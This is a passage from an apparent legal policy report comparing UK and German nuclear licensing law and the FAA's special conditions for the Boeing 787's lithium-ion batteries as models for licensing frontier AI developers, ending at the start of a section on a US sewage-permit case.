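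In *R (Lumba) v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy. The Home Office's published policy presumed that it would release foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but from 2006 to 2008 officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Court said that people are entitled to know enough about a policy to make informed arguments before officials apply it to them, though it accepted that national security might justify keeping some policies secret. The two claimants won only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them anyway.

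Unwritten safety practice belongs to the operators, so it is not in itself an unpublished ONR policy. But if ONR's managers privately tell inspectors to treat one operator's practice as the minimum for everyone, ONR then has a policy, and under *Lumba* it should publish that policy and apply it openly. It must also consider arguments for an exception, since British courts do not let public bodies apply a policy so rigidly that they ignore the individual case.

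The 1965 Act provides no appeal against a condition, so a licensee that wanted to rely on any of these decisions would have to seek judicial review, normally within three months. Courts would be reluctant to overrule ONR on an engineering question, but more willing to intervene if ONR had pursued an improper purpose or hidden its policy.

### The Taskforce's findings

In 2025 the Prime Minister asked John Fingleton, an economist, to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. Its final report, published that November, found that regulators and licensees had focused on lowering risk and neglected whether further reductions were "reasonably practicable", and that they often treated relevant good practice as mandatory. When the newest plant adopts an extra precaution, it becomes good practice for the next plant, so standards keep rising even if the risk has not increased.

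The report's clearest example concerns Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, whose design British regulators assessed before anyone applied for a site licence. The company put the pool for used fuel on the operating deck, as is usual for that type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. One alternative they suggested was a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the dispute had taken a good deal of time and money.

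The company gave way on another point, adding expensive filters to the ventilation system. Fingleton says these reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that refers to the limit for the public, the filters lowered a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by about one in 200 million. The report partly blames licensees for such decisions, because they find it easier to pay for a safety measure than to argue against it. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on a new facility by persuading regulators to accept more proportionate protection against earthquakes.

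These examples are persuasive about particular decisions, but they do not show how common such decisions are. Outsiders cannot check the case studies because Fingleton did not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. He also acknowledged that regulation is only one cause of the industry's delays. Even so, the way good practice becomes compulsory should worry anyone designing AI licences, because many of the safeguards developers use are still experimental.

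The Taskforce wanted to keep goal-setting. It wanted government to define tolerable risk, and ONR to presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level was already as low as reasonably practicable. It also recommended replacing gross disproportion with a proportionality test that would consider the hazard, the cost and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon says this test is substantively the same as one it had proposed to the Taskforce.

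### The case for caution

Defenders of the present system point out that the Basic Safety Objectives are not binding, because inspectors use them only to decide when to stop pressing for improvements. Fingleton replies that ONR describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so licensees understandably treat them as targets. He is probably right that licensees do this, but clearer guidance could correct it without a change in the law.

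The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, more than a hundred times the lower benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts for the public. But on the linear model, an extra dose adds the same risk whatever a person already receives, which weakens the Taskforce's comparison with natural radiation. A better argument against spending heavily to reach the benchmark is that the risk at that level, one death in a million people a year, is small, and that the money might save more lives elsewhere.

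The Taskforce itself accepted that the industry has an excellent safety record and that people trust its regulators. In *Nuclear regulations in transition* (2025), Peter Bishop, a safety-case specialist who has long worked within the system, conceded that the Taskforce's interim report made some valid points. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers have been more concerned that the reforms could weaken regulatory independence and established principles of administrative law (*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, 2026). In August they added that efforts to save time should not remove appropriate caution, since a failure could be catastrophic.

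Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because a bad reactor they approve may cause an accident that everyone remembers, while people never learn that they lost cheaper or cleaner electricity when a good one is refused. This supports Fingleton's view that ministers should decide how much risk the public ought to accept. It doesn't justify ministers influencing the decision on a particular reactor, and the Taskforce wanted ONR to remain independent in those decisions.

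### Reform since November 2025

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 but softened some of the most important. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises legislation to define "grossly disproportionate", whereas the Taskforce had wanted to replace that test. An expert panel would clarify which risks are broadly acceptable, and regulators would implement its advice "as appropriate". The government kept the linear model and the legal dose limits. It also said that licensees should be the ones to identify relevant good practice, including practice from other dangerous industries.

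The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. At present, if ONR relaxed a condition to help the economy, the decision would be open to challenge because section 4 concerns safety. A wider statutory purpose would remove much of that objection. It will need careful drafting, though, because it would also make it harder to tell whether ONR had judged a plant safe enough or had accepted more risk because the plant was useful.

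The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has cooperated, revising its licensing guide in April and opening a consultation on its Safety Assessment Principles in July. The final version of the principles is due in December 2026. ONR's new policy on good practice lists sources that inspectors may consider, from approved codes to international practice. In August, 39 Essex Chambers judged that none of ONR's changes so far amounted to a radical reset of licensing.

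Ministers have been slower, and at the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, Wangmo reports. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The government still aimed to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*). Until the new definitions are in place, a licensee that wants to refuse an expensive precaution must still rely on *Edwards*, and ONR may not accept its calculation.

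## German nuclear licences and the state of science and technology

Section 7(2) of Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 allows a nuclear licence only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that the "state of science and technology" requires. This phrase is a dynamic reference, like "reasonably practicable" in Britain, so the precautions it requires change as knowledge advances. A precaution is required if current science shows that it is necessary, whereas British law weighs the precaution against its cost. If nobody can yet provide a necessary precaution, German officials must refuse the licence.

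The applicant must also be reliable, employ qualified people, be able to pay compensation and protect the plant against attack. The applicant must supply the evidence of safety, and the authorities can refuse a licence if it is insufficient (Winter 2013, *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*).

Parliament ended the licensing of new nuclear power plants in 2002, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. According to the environment ministry's *Constitution and Laws*, the "state of science and technology" test now matters only when an operator modifies or dismantles an existing plant. But German court decisions on the test deal directly with how much a legislature may leave open when it licenses a dangerous technology.

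### Three standards and a concrete shell

German safety laws use three expressions for how advanced a precaution must be, and the Federal Constitutional Court compared them in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The difference can be illustrated with a safety device from a later dispute, a concrete shell around a reactor's pressure vessel, which is the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. The shell is meant to protect the surroundings if the vessel bursts.

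- *Generally accepted rules of technology.* Officials ask what most practising engineers accept. If most of them consider a reactor safe without the shell, the operator doesn't need one, even if a few engineers have good evidence that it would help. This is easy to apply, but it lags behind new techniques.
- *State of technology.* Officials look at the most advanced methods available. If engineers had developed a workable shell, officials could require it although the profession had not generally accepted it. They would find the facts harder to establish, because they could no longer rely on the majority's opinion.
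- *State of science and technology.* Officials start from what scientists know about the hazard. If that knowledge shows that the plant must be protected against a burst, the operator must provide the protection. If nobody can build an adequate shell, the plant gets no licence.

English translations tend to blur the difference between the state of technology and the strictest standard, the state of science and technology. BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, translates the strictest standard as "state of the art in science and technology", while "state of the art" alone usually translates the state of technology. EU law on AI also uses "state of the art".

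The distinction would matter a great deal in a licence for a frontier developer. The "state-of-the-art alignment techniques" that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 are closest to the state of technology. A developer could meet that standard by using the best technique available, even if researchers knew it was not good enough. Under the state of science and technology, the regulator would have to refuse the licence in that case.

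The choice of standard also determines when an unwritten safety practice becomes legally relevant. Under the generally accepted rules, a testing method would qualify once most competent developers had accepted it, much like relevant good practice in Britain. Under the state of technology, a method could qualify even if only one laboratory used it. The strictest standard, the state of science and technology, could require a precaution that no laboratory had adopted.

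### Kalkar and the complaint that the law was too vague

In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, a reactor designed to produce plutonium while it generates power. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a reactor, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), a summary of the referral, the administrative court believed that section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it let officials license fast breeders.

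The Constitutional Court upheld the section. It agreed that parliament must itself make the crucial decisions in fundamental matters, especially when they affect basic rights. Whether to allow nuclear power is such a decision, and so are the basic rules for licensing it. But parliament had settled both in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered fast breeders too, and it did not have to declare separately that it accepted their particular risks.

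After passing a law, Parliament may have a constitutional duty to reconsider it if unforeseen developments call the original decision into question. The judges saw no such need in 1978, because Kalkar was a prototype and nobody would decide on the large-scale use of breeders before the 1990s. They also declined to predict whether the technology would prove useful or harmful, since the law offered no criteria for answering that question.

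The Federal Constitutional Court conceded that an open term leaves officials, and judges if there is a dispute, to give the law its specific content. It accepted this because rigid safety rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back technical development and might protect people less well. It also considered officials better placed to keep adjusting the precautions. The court called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

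This reasoning works particularly well against a neighbour, who has no complaint about fair notice. The farmer wanted more safety, and a standard that rises with knowledge provides it. A company fined for falling behind the latest research could complain that it lacked fair notice, as General Electric did over its solvent, and *Kalkar* does not fully resolve that complaint. Section 7(2) mostly avoids the problem because it is a test for obtaining a licence, so the applicant can find out what the authorities require before it builds anything.

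### Residual risk

The Constitutional Court allowed officials to license a nuclear plant even though they could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty. Parliament had not accepted any residual damage, however, and the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible. The more serious the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be. In the ministry's translation, uncertainties beyond the threshold of "practical rationality" are inescapable, and all citizens must bear them as a socially acceptable burden.

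Winter reports that experts commonly put the limit for the worst accident, a core meltdown with a leak in the containment, at about one in a million per reactor per year. At that rate, 17 reactors running for 32 years each would have had a combined chance of about 1 in 1,800 of one. After Chernobyl in 1986, the authorities accepted that this accident was more likely than they had assumed, and began to allow a controlled release of radioactivity to keep the containment from exploding.

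Which risks count as residual also depends on the facility. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, held that operators had to take precautions against terrorist attacks. But in its *Judgment of 21 January 2021*, the court allowed officials to treat a deliberate plane crash as a residual risk for new storage areas at Isar 1, a closed plant in Bavaria. The areas would hold only low- and medium-level radioactive material, and terrorists would have little reason to target them. An AI regulator could similarly treat the theft of a frontier model's weights differently from the theft of a small model's weights.

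### Wyhl and the rules that bind judges

The dispute over the concrete shell concerned a plant planned at Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine, where protesters had occupied the building site for nine months in 1975. The administrative court in Freiburg found that the pressure vessel needed the shell. A higher court overruled it for exaggerating the safety requirements, and the Federal Administrative Court did the same in December 1985.

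The 1985 judgment made the executive responsible for identifying and assessing risks. Officials must consider dissenting scientific opinions as well as the mainstream view. Courts review whether officials investigated properly and were cautious enough, but do not decide which scientist is right.

*Wyhl* also changed the status of some administrative rules. Ministries issue administrative rules to tell officials how to apply a statute, and the rules ordinarily bind only those officials. One of the rules in *Wyhl* set out how to calculate the radiation dose people would receive from a plant's discharges. In an earlier case, the Federal Administrative Court had treated technical rules of this type as expert opinions prepared in advance, as Hwang (2011) recounts in *Normkonkretisierende Verwaltungsvorschriften im Umweltrecht*. In *Wyhl*, the court held that a rule giving specific content to an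 open statutory term also binds the courts, within the limits of the statute.

The binding effect depends on several conditions. *Wyhl* itself required that the rule rest on investigations free of arbitrariness, and that it lead officials to sufficiently conservative estimates. A later decision added that:

- the ministry must have respected higher-ranking law and taken account of the essential knowledge and experience available when it made the rule
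- advances in science and technology must not have overtaken the rule
- an extensive consultation must have come first, in order to gather existing experience and scientific knowledge.

Legal scholars add that a judge need not apply the rule to a case so unusual that those who made the rule did not have it in mind.

This binding effect distinguishes a *Wyhl* rule from American guidance. The German courts' deference is closer to what *Loper Bright* still allows when Congress has delegated a choice. German judges normally interpret undefined legal terms themselves, but made an exception here because they read section 7(2) as leaving the assessment to officials.

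Judges have since resisted making the exception too wide. In *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), a case about stored fuel from the Unterweser plant, the Federal Administrative Court warned that courts must not reduce review to a plausibility check by demanding too much detail from claimants. Parliament later added section 44(3), a provision on deference, to the Act. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg (2024), the state's higher administrative court, thought the constitution probably requires judges to keep applying their existing standards in principle.

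Neighbours of nuclear plants have more access to the courts in Germany than in the United States or Britain. They have an individual right to precautions against nuclear risks, and in one case the claimant lived 60 kilometres from the plant. But they cannot demand that the authorities reduce residual risk further, so the scope of their right depends heavily on which risks officials classify as residual.

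### Conditions when the licence is granted

Section 36 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets the general rules for conditions. If an applicant has a legal right to a permission, officials may attach a condition only if a statute allows it or the condition ensures that the applicant meets the legal requirements. If officials have discretion to refuse the permission, they have more freedom to attach conditions. In either case, a condition may not defeat the purpose of the permission. Officials have some discretion to refuse nuclear licences, which the Constitutional Court accepted in *Kalkar* because of the uncertainty and the possible damage. Section 17 of the Atomic Energy Act also expressly allows conditions.

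German lawyers distinguish a *Bedingung*, a condition on which the licence depends, from an *Auflage*, a separate duty that officials can enforce. If a developer could release a model only after an outside team had tested it, the test would be a *Bedingung*, and the developer would have no licence to release the model before then. A duty to repeat the test every three months would be an *Auflage*. A developer that missed one of these repeat tests would keep its licence, but officials could order the test or, in a serious case, revoke the licence. Section 36 also lets officials set an expiry date or reserve the right to add duties later.

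### New obligations and who pays for them

An existing licence does not automatically change when the state of science and technology advances. If a neighbour challenges a licence, the court judges it by the knowledge available when officials granted it. When an operator changes part of a plant, only the parts affected must meet the newest standard. In the Isar 1 case, an environmental association argued that the old reactor type no longer met modern safety standards. The Federal Administrative Court replied that this might be true but made no difference, because the operating licence remained binding and officials had to examine only the dismantling.

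Officials can use section 17 to make an operator keep up with new knowledge. It lets them add obligations after granting the licence if these are necessary to protect people, property or national security. They might do so because safety technology has improved, research shows that emissions are more harmful than previously thought, or parts have worn out.

Section 18 determines who pays for improvements that the authorities demand. The operator pays if a significant danger has arisen from the plant itself. The state must compensate the operator if the danger is less than significant or results from outside changes, such as more aircraft flying over from a new airport. The state pays nothing for making an operator correct a breach of its existing licence. Winter points out that a significant danger is hard to prove, so authorities who demand an improvement usually risk having to pay for it.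 Operators of other dangerous industrial plants must adopt better technology at their own expense.

Under the American backfit rule, the operator pays for an improvement that the regulator has justified, whereas German law can make the taxpayer pay. If a legislature copied section 18 for AI, a developer would pay to fix a serious danger in its own model, but could claim compensation if the model had become more dangerous only because laboratory equipment had become cheaper. Such compensation seems generous to a company that chose to release the model, and it would discourage a regulator with a small budget from acting.

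After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German states ordered eight old plants to shut for three months at the federal government's request. To avoid paying compensation, they relied on section 19, which permits a temporary shutdown without compensation if a situation may endanger life, health or property. The operators objected that an accident in Japan had not changed the condition of German plants. The courts held the orders against the two Biblis reactors unlawful, partly because the state of Hesse had not consulted their owner, RWE (World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*). The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeals (Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*).

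By then parliament had closed the plants permanently by statute. The Federal Constitutional Court's *E.ON Kernkraft GmbH* (2016) largely upheld that statute as a reasonable limit on property rights but found some violations. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm that represented one operator, reports that the Court found in 2020 that parliament had still not remedied them. Parliament could lawfully do most of what officials had failed to do by order, which fits the division of responsibility in *Kalkar*.

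### Whether experts end up making the law

One objection to laws that refer to current science is that they let scientists decide what is legal. This objection is strong when a law refers to a particular document, including any later changes to it. If a licence required a developer to follow an industry body's testing handbook "as amended from time to time", the body could relax the licence by editing the handbook, without the agreement of the legislature or the regulator. Referring to a dated edition prevents this, but the edition will become outdated.

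Section 7(2) names no document or committee, so officials must determine the current state of scientific knowledge themselves. They can reject an expert report, which is only evidence. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a pressure vessel will burst, but how much risk is acceptable is a political question. State governments stopped the projects at Wyhl and Kalkar for political reasons after courts had upheld the licences, and the Kalkar reactor was finished but never ran.

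The objection has more force against the officials who write *Wyhl* rules. Hwang argues that the doctrine misreads open statutory terms as incomplete law that binds no one until the executive fills it in. Judges then check a rule mainly against scientific progress, and the statute hardly constrains it. This is a fair criticism of a court that stops asking what parliament meant. But the Freiburg court's approach, in which judges choose between the views of opposing engineers, would not obviously bring the result closer to what parliament meant.

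Public participation is a better check on officials, but German courts have given it little weight. Anyone may read a nuclear licence application, object to it and attend the hearing. According to Winter, courts have hardly ever found a procedural mistake serious enough to matter, partly because they investigate the facts themselves and then conclude that the mistake made no difference. In the later Mülheim-Kärlich case, dissenting Constitutional Court judges argued that where the law sets no precise standard, the procedure itself has to produce reasonable safety decisions. On that view, a regulator that ignored an objector's evidence should have to reconsider the licence, even if a court thinks the plant is probably safe.

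## Special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries

German nuclear law relies on one open phrase in a statute to keep safety requirements up to date with current knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead publishes detailed safety rules for each class of aircraft, and adds special conditions for a single design when it has a feature that the rules do not cover. The FAA did this in 2007 for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The conditions had a firm legal basis, and they prohibited almost exactly the kind of battery failure that occurred on two of the aircraft in January 2013.

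### How the FAA approves a design

Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. Section 21.17 of the FAA's regulations, *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the manufacturer to meet any special conditions and, with some exceptions, the rules in force on the day it applied. Freezing the rules protects a company from rule changes during the years it spends on a design. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. But the protection is incomplete, because the FAA can write special conditions after the manufacturer applies.

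The FAA's power to write special conditions comes from section 21.16 of its rules. The FAA may use this power only if the published rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards because of a "novel or unusual design feature". If officials only think an old rule is too lax for ordinary aircraft, they have to amend the rule.

Special conditions must contain the standards that the FAA finds necessary for "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". A manufacturer could therefore object if the FAA used a new feature as an excuse to demand a safer aircraft than the regulations require of other manufacturers. A legislature could not simply copy this wording for frontier models, because no established rules set a level of safety for a new condition to match.

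American licence conditions are normally orders, but the FAA treats special conditions as rules. Its *What is a special condition?* (2023) defines one as "a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design".

The public can often comment on a requirement for one company's product before the FAA makes it final. The FAA's *Special Conditions* proposal of April 2007 gave the public 45 days to comment on the requirements for the 787's batteries. Sometimes the agency issues final conditions first and invites comments afterwards, as it did in June 2007 with its *Special Conditions* for the 777-300ER, which also concerned lithium-ion batteries.

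The FAA writes a special condition when no adequate rule covers a hazard, whereas a finding of equivalent safety deals with a design that does not comply with an existing rule. Suppose a rule requires two latches on a door, and a manufacturer proposes one latch with a sensor that prevents take-off unless the door is shut. The FAA may still certify the aircraft if other factors have "compensated for" the missing latch and provide equivalent safety. The 787's certificate rested on several findings of equivalent safety and on special conditions for 13 subjects besides these batteries.

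### What was new, and what the FAA required

The FAA's battery rules for large aircraft dated from 1965 and mostly reworded older ones. After the spread of nickel-cadmium batteries led to more fires in small aircraft, the agency added rules for that type in 1977 and 1978. In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries to power the 787's flight-control electronics, emergency lights and flight recorders. Two larger ones would serve as the main battery and the starter battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity.

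The FAA's final *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787 described problems that makers of mobile phones and electric cars had already encountered. Overcharging a cell can deposit unstable metallic lithium, which may ignite. Discharging a cell too far can permanently reduce its capacity without the crew noticing. Some cells contain a flammable liquid, unlike older aircraft batteries. Lithium-ion cells are also more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell produces heat faster than it loses it and keeps getting hotter.

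The FAA replaced four paragraphs of its battery rule with nine requirements for the 787's lithium-ion batteries:

- *Heat (conditions 1, 2, 6 and 7).* Cells had to stay at safe temperatures and pressures in any foreseeable use. The design had to "preclude" thermal runaway. The installation had to protect essential systems from the greatest heat that a short circuit could produce, in the whole battery or in one cell. An automatic system had to control charging and disconnect a battery that overheated or failed.
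- *Gas, fire and leaks (conditions 3, 4 and 5).* Explosive or toxic gas could not build up in hazardous quantities. The batteries had to satisfy the fire-protection rule for flammable fluids, which the FAA had not previously applied to batteries in large aircraft. Leaking fluid could not seriously damage nearby equipment.
- *Charge and maintenance (conditions 8 and 9).* The crew had to receive a warning if an essential battery was too low for departure. Maintenance instructions had to cover regular capacity checks and the storage of spares.

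Condition 2, on runaway, turned out to matter most. Conditions 1 and 3 allowed certain failures if Boeing could show that they were "extremely remote", which in aviation means less than once in 10 million flight hours. Condition 2 had no such exception, but it did not specify a test or which causes of runaway Boeing had to consider.

### The pilots' comments

The FAA received comments only from the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. The union wanted to keep battery gases out of the cabin, and the FAA pointed to condition 3, which limits hazardous gas. The union also asked who would see the low-charge warning, a question the FAA left to a later evaluation of the flight deck. When the union asked what would happen if the automatic disconnect failed, the FAA replied that condition 7 already required protection in that event.

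The union's main concern was fire. It sent the FAA a 2006 report by the agency itself, which had found that a relatively small fire could make a lithium-ion cell forcefully release its flammable liquid. The union first asked for a means of extinguishing battery fires in flight. In August, after the comment period had closed, it explained by email that any battery fire was unacceptable and that prevention had to be the priority.

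The FAA replied that it intended the conditions to prevent such fires, and issued all nine as proposed. It did not explain what would protect the aircraft if prevention failed. A court applying *State Farm* would probably still have accepted the reply, because the FAA had considered each comment and had no duty to adopt every precaution commenters suggested.

### How Boeing was to show compliance

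Boeing and the FAA agreed on the methods in a separate certification plan. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing said the FAA approved a revised plan in January 2007 and let the company begin the work. The FAA proposed the conditions three months later, although it had set out its concerns in an internal paper in March 2006. Boeing had to keep the plan up to date as the design developed.

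Boeing hired Thales, a French firm, to design the power system that included the two large batteries, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Japan to design and make the batteries. These suppliers carried out the analyses and tests, which Boeing reviewed. The FAA then decided whether the design complied, relying partly on Boeing employees whom it had authorised to act on its behalf.

In its 2009 safety assessment, Boeing classed a battery fire as catastrophic, which meant it had to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. It classed smoke without fire as hazardous, with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it concentrated on preventing that. It accepted that a short circuit inside a cell could make that cell vent smoke, but assumed that thermal runaway would not spread to the other seven cells in the battery.

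This assumption rested largely on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell of a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours grew warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa judged the likelihood of such an event from its experience with about 14,000 similar cells in industrial service, none of which had failed. On this basis, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

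Two earlier battery failures had been warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire while another supplier was charging it. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system. The FAA knew of both events. Each led to a redesign, but the changes dealt mainly with charging and discharging.

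### January 2013

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a 787 that Japan Airlines had owned for 18 days. The aircraft was parked at a gate in Boston, and the passengers and crew had already left. A mechanic saw two flames, each about three inches long, at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one received a minor burn.

On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The FAA issued an emergency order that day under its power to correct unsafe aircraft. The published order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), barred operators from flying the aircraft until they modified the battery system or took other action that the FAA approved. Only one American airline had the 787 in service, but authorities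 abroad grounded the aircraft too. The FAA had to prove only that the batteries were unsafe, not that Boeing had broken a special condition.

The grounding lasted 100 days, until a new directive took effect on 26 April. By then Boeing had added insulation between the cells and changed the charger. It had also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The NTSB observed that the special conditions had not required this enclosure.

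The main battery later vented on a 787 delivered in June 2013. Japan's aviation authority, JCAB, found residue around the outside vent but no damage next to the enclosure, so the new design had contained the failure without preventing it. Read strictly, condition 2 prohibits thermal runaway even in a single cell, so the FAA seems to have accepted containment as sufficient.

### The prediction and the result

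When the second battery failed, the world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours. Taking 52,000 as the figure:

- Events expected at Boeing's rate: 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052
- Events observed: 2
- Observed rate: one in 52,000 ÷ 2 = 26,000 flight hours
- Observed rate compared with predicted rate: 2 ÷ 0.0052 = about 385 times as high

If Boeing's rate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The comparison is a little unfair to Boeing, because a count that stops just after a failure exaggerates the rate. Japan's accident investigators, the JTSB, later counted three events in less than 250,000 flight hours, still 120 times the 0.025 expected at Boeing's rate. If Boeing meant its rate to apply separately to each of the two large batteries, both multiples fall by half, but the estimate is still far too low.

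The 14,000 industrial cells might have been enough evidence for a figure of this size if they had been used under the same conditions. When nothing has failed, a common rule is to estimate the highest plausible failure rate as three divided by the total running time. For a battery with eight cells, a limit of one failure in 10 million hours therefore requires 240 million cell hours without a failure. Fourteen thousand cells would reach that in about two years of continuous use. But an aircraft battery undergoes repeated changes of altitude and must deliver a very high current to start the auxiliary power unit. The NTSB found no documented comparison between these stresses and those of industrial use.

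### Why one nail test was not enough

After the fires, the NTSB had Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company, repeat the nail test. The JTSB ran three more tests. The important differences were the temperature and whether the battery case was electrically grounded, as it is in the aircraft.

| Test | Grounded | Temperature | Did runaway spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | No |
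| UL | Yes | 11–14°C | No |
| UL | No | 70°C | Yes, to all of them |
| JTSB | No | 30°C | No |
| JTSB | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

GS Yuasa had tested a cool, ungrounded battery, the most favourable combination. Boeing allowed the battery to operate at up to 70°C, and the runaway spread in both later tests at that temperature. In its recommendations to the FAA, JTSB (2014) emphasised the ground wire, which lets a large current flow through the battery case after a short circuit. However, UL's cool, grounded battery behaved better than the one in Boston, perhaps because UL had not reproduced all the aircraft's connections to ground. Each test was run only once, so chance could also account for some of the differences.

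An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. It might rightly require that a model not help anyone build a biological weapon. But if the developer tested the model without the search tools and laboratory software that customers would connect to it, a good result would show little about whether the released product complied.

### Which part of the system failed

The FAA had adequate legal power to set the conditions. The batteries were plainly novel, the agency had consulted the public and given reasons, and Boeing knew the final wording almost four years before it received its certificate. If someone had challenged the conditions in court in 2007, the FAA would very probably have won.

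The content of the conditions was partly at fault. Condition 2 required Boeing to prevent thermal runaway completely, which no manufacturer could guarantee, and none of the nine conditions expressly required Boeing to show what would happen if runaway began anyway. Requiring Boeing to force one cell of an installed battery into runaway and prove that the aircraft remained safe would have been less absolute but much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

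The NTSB put more weight on how the battery was tested and checked. It found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and that the FAA had not noticed. Boeing's safety assessment did not explicitly state its central assumption, that runaway would stay in one cell. No document linked each special condition to the relevant hazards and assumptions and to the tests meant to satisfy it. FAA engineers could therefore approve the whole plan without seeing that it included no runaway test for condition 2. FlightGlobal reported that other federal agencies already knew that a nail test could not show whether runaway would spread, but the FAA had relied only on Boeing's expertise.

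Supervision of the factory was weak as well. Neither Boeing nor the FAA audited GS Yuasa before the fires. The FAA did not select the company for inspection because the agency's local office had classed the battery as a redundant system. Thales audited the company twice but found no fault in how the cells were made. When the NTSB visited, it found that the manufacturing process could leave debris and wrinkles inside a cell, and that the factory's scans were too coarse to detect them reliably.

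French investigators, whose comments the NTSB attached to its report, accepted that a short circuit had led to thermal runaway. They objected that nobody had found the root cause of the short circuit, and that no debris had been found in the Boston battery. They were right to distinguish a possible cause from a proven one. But their objection does not excuse the certification, because Boeing had already recognised that a cell might short-circuit and had misjudged what would happen next.

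In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and "met its intended safety level". That is a reasonable view of the aircraft as a whole, since nobody died and the redesigned battery kept a later failure contained, but it is hard to defend for the original battery, which missed Boeing's own target by a factor of roughly a hundred or more.

### Later standards and practice

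In 2008, a year after the FAA wrote its conditions, an industry committee under the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-311, a standard for rechargeable lithium batteries. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa had members on the committee, and the FAA accepted the standard as a way of showing compliance with special conditions. But in May 2014 the NTSB told the FAA that there was still no standard test for thermal runaway under realistic conditions. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Warns B787 Battery Certification Deficient* (2014) quotes the NTSB's warning that batteries already in service "might not have adequately accounted for" internal short circuits.

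The NTSB asked the FAA to require a test that forces one cell into runaway, with the battery installed as it would be in the aircraft and under the worst conditions. It also wanted independent experts to advise on new technology from early in the certification process. The FAA replied in August 2014 that it was working with RTCA to add such a test to DO-311 and would meanwhile tell each applicant which tests it would accept. It also began reviewing batteries it had already approved. The NTSB welcomed this but worried that a standard for the battery alone might not cover how a manufacturer installs it. RTCA published the revised standard, DO-311A, in December 2017, with tests that force cells into runaway.

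The testing therefore became more uniform, but the FAA kept imposing the legal requirements one design at a time. It issued *Special Conditions* (2018) for rechargeable lithium batteries in a Textron business jet and *Special Conditions* (2026) for non-rechargeable ones on the Boeing 757. The NRC, by contrast, turned its Fukushima orders into a general rule after about seven years.

Special conditions let the FAA adjust its requirements to each installation while reusing wording that manufacturers know. But the longer the FAA keeps issuing them for lithium batteries, the stranger the word "novel" becomes. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Dassault Falcon 5X described non-rechargeable lithium batteries as "virtually ubiquitous" on new large aircraft. The FAA's legal justification is that it compares a feature with the technology its published rules envisaged, not with what manufacturers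 now sell. On that reading, a battery found in almost every new airliner remains novel until the FAA changes its rules.

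## San Francisco's sewage permit and the Supreme Court

The FAA told Boeing to prevent thermal runaway in the 787's batteries but did not specify how. Some American water permits have gone further and made the holder responsible for the condition of a river or an ocean. In *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the leading decision on such conditions, the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Clean Water Act does not authorise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to impose them.

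### How a discharge permit works

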